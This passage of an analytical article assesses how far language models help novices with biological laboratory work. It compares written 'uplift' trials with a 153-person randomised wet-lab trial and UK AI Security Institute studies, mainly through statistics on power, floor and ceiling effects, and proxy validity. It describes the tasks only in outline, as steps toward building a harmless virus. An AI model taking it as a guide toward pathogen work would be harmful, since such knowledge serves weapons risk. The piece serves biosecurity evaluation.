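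Developers have conceded most of these gaps. Anthropic called its written trials imperfect proxies, naming tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence as factors they miss. It also wrote in the Claude Opus 4 card, as quoted by Ho and Berg, that its best estimates of real-world uplift "rely on a probabilistic model". OpenAI had already acknowledged in its GPT-4 study that information alone is not enough to make a weapon.

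OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) argues that existing benchmarks for AI agents may be too tidy, because everyday laboratory work also involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Written trials have the same limitation, since no experiments fail in them.

Anthropic's list does not include secrecy. Ho and Berg quote virologists who say that suitable laboratories are "difficult to acquire without being noticed". Meta's graders did score plans for avoiding detection, but writing such a plan is much easier than carrying it out.

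Laboratory trials close only some of these gaps. Ho and Berg warned that such trials may overstate uplift if the researchers supply a laboratory that an attacker would have to build, or if the substitute task is too simple. The trials may also understate uplift, because an attacker could take more time and be more determined than the participants.

### Anthropic's pilot with eight people

Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in 2024 and disclosed it in its September 2025 post for sceptics. Eight people carried out basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did "surprisingly well on all tasks", including the internet-only group.

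We can conclude very little from this result. If four people had Claude and four did not, a one-sided test at the 5% level could have detected a difference in success on a task only if all four with Claude succeeded and all four without it failed. That became impossible because the internet group did well. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect, because people already near the top of a scale have little room to improve. The protocols were basic and the model is now old, so the pilot is also weak evidence about harder work or newer models.

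Anthropic thought the pilot was more informative about tacit knowledge. If novices can do laboratory work with only a search engine, lack of practice may be a weaker barrier than many people assume. That is a fair inference about basic protocols, but we would expect practice to matter least for those. Anthropic wrote that the pilot gave no strong evidence about uplift either way, and that it was co-sponsoring a larger study.

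*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Employees who had never done laboratory work tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless marker, using either an AI reasoning model or only the internet. This is closer to real bench work than any written task, but this trial too was only a pilot.

### 153 novices and five laboratory tasks

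*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026 and matches Anthropic's description of the larger trial. It reports a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The funders, including Sentinel Bio and the industry group Frontier Model Forum, advised on the design but had no authority over it.

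The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to a control group with only the internet. The other 77 also had the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the automated filters that block dangerous content. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, including AI summaries in search results. Four control participants later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

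Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total. They worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the researchers used unrelated materials for each task, so nobody carried out a dangerous procedure from beginning to end.

For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

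The trial used laboratory measurements instead of a rubric. Two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed those from both groups, so the assessors did not know who had used a model. This avoids two weaknesses of written trials, where long, orderly text can raise a score and its style can reveal which group a participant was in.

The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks.

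| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Core: growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Core: assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Core: producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Extra: measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

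Five people in the control group and four in the model group completed the core tasks (p = 0.76), so the trial gave no evidence that the models helped people finish.

The clearest difference was in growing cells, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80% against 62.5%, and the p-value fell to 0.025. That second result deserves less weight than it may seem to, because dropping the people who attended less can upset the balance that random assignment created. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks used as secondary outcomes would also have required a p-value of about 0.013. Hong and colleagues decided against a correction because each task tests a different skill.

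### The 1.4× estimate

Because the researchers learned so little from the main outcome, they also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model treats the tasks as related, so each task's results inform the estimates for the others, and it allows for differences in participants' skill. They did this analysis after the trial, and it was not in the original plan.

The model's estimate for a typical task of this kind is 1.42×, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On its assumptions, the probability that the language models helped at all is 85.5%. The estimate for completing the core tasks is 1.32×, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. These are reasonable summaries of weak data, and they suggest a modest benefit. But the 1.42× describes success at one task, so it doesn't measure the increase in the chance of building a virus.

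The upper limits are a little below 2.8×, the uplift that Anthropic had called acceptable, so the models of mid-2025 would pass if we applied that threshold here. Anthropic originally derived it for real-world trials, and this trial is closer to those than any written trial is. The comparison is still loose, because Anthropic had a complete attack in mind, while these participants did separate tasks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

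### When only five people succeed

A floor effect, the opposite of the ceiling effect in Anthropic's pilot, occurs when tasks are so hard that nearly everyone fails, which leaves little room for the groups to differ.

When they planned the trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of the control group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the model group (about 31) to complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% in a survey, but both sets of predictions were far too high.

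Because five people in the control group succeeded, the difference would have been significant only if at least 13 of the 77 people with models had succeeded, about 2.6 times the control group's rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even a tripling of the odds, to a rate of about 17%, would have gone undetected roughly a quarter of the time.

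The ratio of 0.79 is equally fragile. Two more successes in the model group would have raised it to 1.18, turning an apparent disadvantage into an apparent benefit. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the 6.6% success rate.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence" that the models did not have a large effect. This cautious reading seems right, because the trial makes a fivefold increase very unlikely but could easily have missed a 50% increase, or even a doubling.

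The low success rates also show that novices with internet access found the core tasks much harder than experts had predicted, mainly because of the DNA and virus work. Growing cells was easier than expected, even though it requires sterile technique and judging cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Laboratory tasks are evidently hard for different reasons, and whether a task relies on "tacit knowledge" is a poor guide to whether a beginner will fail at it.

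### How far people got

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into steps, from starting work to meeting the final standard. People with models were ahead at 21 of 22 steps, all but the final step in assembling DNA. Active Site counts the steps differently in its summary and reports 16 of 17, with the same exception.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 22 steps are not independent. Someone who gives up at the second step also fails all the later ones, so if a few more people with models happened to get started, that group would tend to stay ahead all the way through. A better analysis counts each person once per task, by the furthest step they reached. It puts the probability that the models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

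The milestones that the researchers had registered in advance show a similar but weaker pattern:

| Task | Reached the milestone, internet only | Reached the milestone, internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 64.5% | 75.3% |
| Assembling DNA | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Producing the virus | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| Measuring RNA | 9.2% | 18.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. In assembling DNA, people with models were ahead at the milestone but behind at the finish, so the researchers would have reported a small benefit if they had stopped at the milestone.

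The models may also have saved time. People with access to them succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average (p = 0.02), and in fewer attempts. Six days would matter little to an attacker with a year to work, but a beginner who gets past the first obstacle sooner may be less likely to give up.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

DNA assembly seems to have limited the model group. Judging by the published percentages, 14 people with models produced the virus, compared with nine in the control group. But only four of the 14 also assembled DNA, compared with five of the nine. These numbers are small, but they fit what the researchers saw in the chat logs, where the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. People with models submitted their first list of materials sooner than the control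 group and were about as likely to get it right.

Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, though 40% never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells.

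In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing that held novices back. They also compared a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong DNA fragments and method with a 2026 model that recommended the right ones.

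A week earlier, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak had warned biosecurity professionals not to rely on attackers' inexperience as a defence. They argued that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

How long the trial's result stays reassuring depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked practice, a better chatbot might not change much, but if the chatbot gave them wrong advice, the next model could remove the obstacle within months. The transcripts suggest that wrong advice explains at least part of the result. They don't show that novices would have succeeded with the right advice, because accuracy of advice is another proxy outcome and no novice went back to the laboratory with the 2026 model.

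### The UK AI Security Institute's protocols

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines written tests with laboratory work. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for a difficult virology procedure. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9, presumably at the 95% level).

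Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 is not an uplift multiplier like Anthropic's. If 20% of the internet group had written feasible protocols, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of the model group did, or 2.7 times the rate. If 50% of the internet group had succeeded, 82% of the model group would have, only 1.6 times the rate. The institute does not report the underlying percentages, so readers can't convert 4.7 into a multiplier.

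The institute scores protocols written by the models themselves on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that an essential component is missing. It then tested "select protocols" in a laboratory to check the scores, which is more than any developer has reported doing for its rubric. But the institute does not say how many protocols it tested or whether any had low scores. If it tested only the best, the results can't show whether low-scoring protocols fail.

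This kind of check also does not show what a novice could do with the protocol. An experienced scientist may correct a vague or slightly wrong instruction without noting it, while a beginner follows it as written.

The institute also studied novices in the laboratory. It reports that they "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates for either claim and no result for a control group, so we can't tell whether the novices needed the model. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success at growing cells. Even where such a link exists, it may be because the keenest participants both ask more questions and work harder.

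### When a written score can stand in for laboratory success

A written score is a good substitute for laboratory success only if, when a model raises people's scores, their success in the laboratory also rises by a predictable amount. Scores and success can be correlated without meeting this condition.

In a hypothetical trial, 20 of 100 people with only the internet write a feasible protocol, and ten of them succeed in the laboratory. With a model, 60 of 100 write a feasible protocol, but many don't understand what they have submitted, and again ten succeed. The rubric appears to work well within each group, because nobody succeeds without a feasible protocol. Yet the model tripled the number of feasible protocols without increasing the number of laboratory successes.

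Researchers can find out whether written trials misstate uplift only by measuring written scores and laboratory success in the same people. They would randomly assign participants to work with or without a model, have them all write a protocol for a harmless procedure, grade it blind, and then have everyone carry it out in the laboratory. If model users do worse in the laboratory than non-users with the same score, written trials overstate uplift by an amount that depends on the size of the difference, whereas if they do better, perhaps because the model helps them repair mistakes, written trials understate it. Repeating the study with several models would show whether the one that raises scores most also raises laboratory success most.

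No published study reports both written scores and laboratory outcomes for the same people. Anthropic's large trials scored documents, and Hong and colleagues measured physical work without grading a protocol first. The UK AI Security Institute reports both kinds of result, but it has not published them for the same people.

Success in a laboratory is itself a proxy for a real attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Active Site study with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expect much of the laboratory effect not to carry over to the real world. This is an informed guess that nobody can test directly.

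### Why the written and laboratory results differ

| | Anthropic's acquisition trial | Protocol study by the UK AI Security Institute | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 to 10 per group | People without a scientific background, number not given | 153 novices |
| Time | Up to two days | Not given | Eight weeks |
| Models | Claude Opus 4 without safeguards | Frontier models, not named | Several mid-2025 models, including Claude Opus 4 |
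| Outcome | Average score for a plan | Feasible protocol or not | Success at laboratory tasks |
| Result | 2.53× | 4.7 times the odds | 0.79× for the core tasks, about 1.4× for a typical task |

These results may mean that written trials overstate how much models help. Claude Opus 4 was available in Active Site's laboratory from the first day, so weaker models can't explain why the benefit there was smaller than in Anthropic's written trial. Benchmarks had also raised expectations. OpenAI's o3, another of the models in the laboratory, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR by one of the trial's organisers (2026). Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write such questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer.

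The floor effect can't account for the whole difference, because 55% of the control group succeeded at growing cells, so that task had no floor effect. The gap between 55% and 69% is about 0.3 standard deviations by a standard conversion, with an upper limit of about 0.7. The written effect in the Opus 4 trial was several times as large, at about 2.9 standard deviations, assuming the ± figures are standard deviations. Growing cells may depend less on planning than other tasks do, but participants also got some of the best advice on that task.

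The other reading is that the laboratory trial was too small and its models too weak to show an effect. The 95% interval for a typical task reaches 2.62×, so it includes Anthropic's 2.53×, although the first is a ratio of success rates and the second a ratio of scores. People with models were ahead at almost every step, but they had only four hours of training and 156 hours of work to finish the tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, since models, tools and users' skills will improve. On this reading, the written trials picked up early an effect that would appear in the laboratory with more people or better models.

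The first reading has more support for mid-2025 models. If they had improved practical work as much as they improved written plans, the effect should have been visible in the cell task, even in a trial of this size. But a smaller effect may still matter, and the trial could not have ruled out a doubling of the success rate on the core tasks.

No laboratory trial of the 2026 models with novices appears to have come out by the end of the year, so neither reading has trial evidence for those models. Active Site has committed to repeating its study as models change. Anthropic's protocol trial suggests that people with newer models write protocols with fewer critical failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found better advice on the DNA task that stopped so many novices in 2025. Both results are changes in proxies for laboratory success. A repeat with the same tasks would show whether laboratory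 success has changed too, if it recruits several hundred people or gives them enough time for more than a handful to finish.
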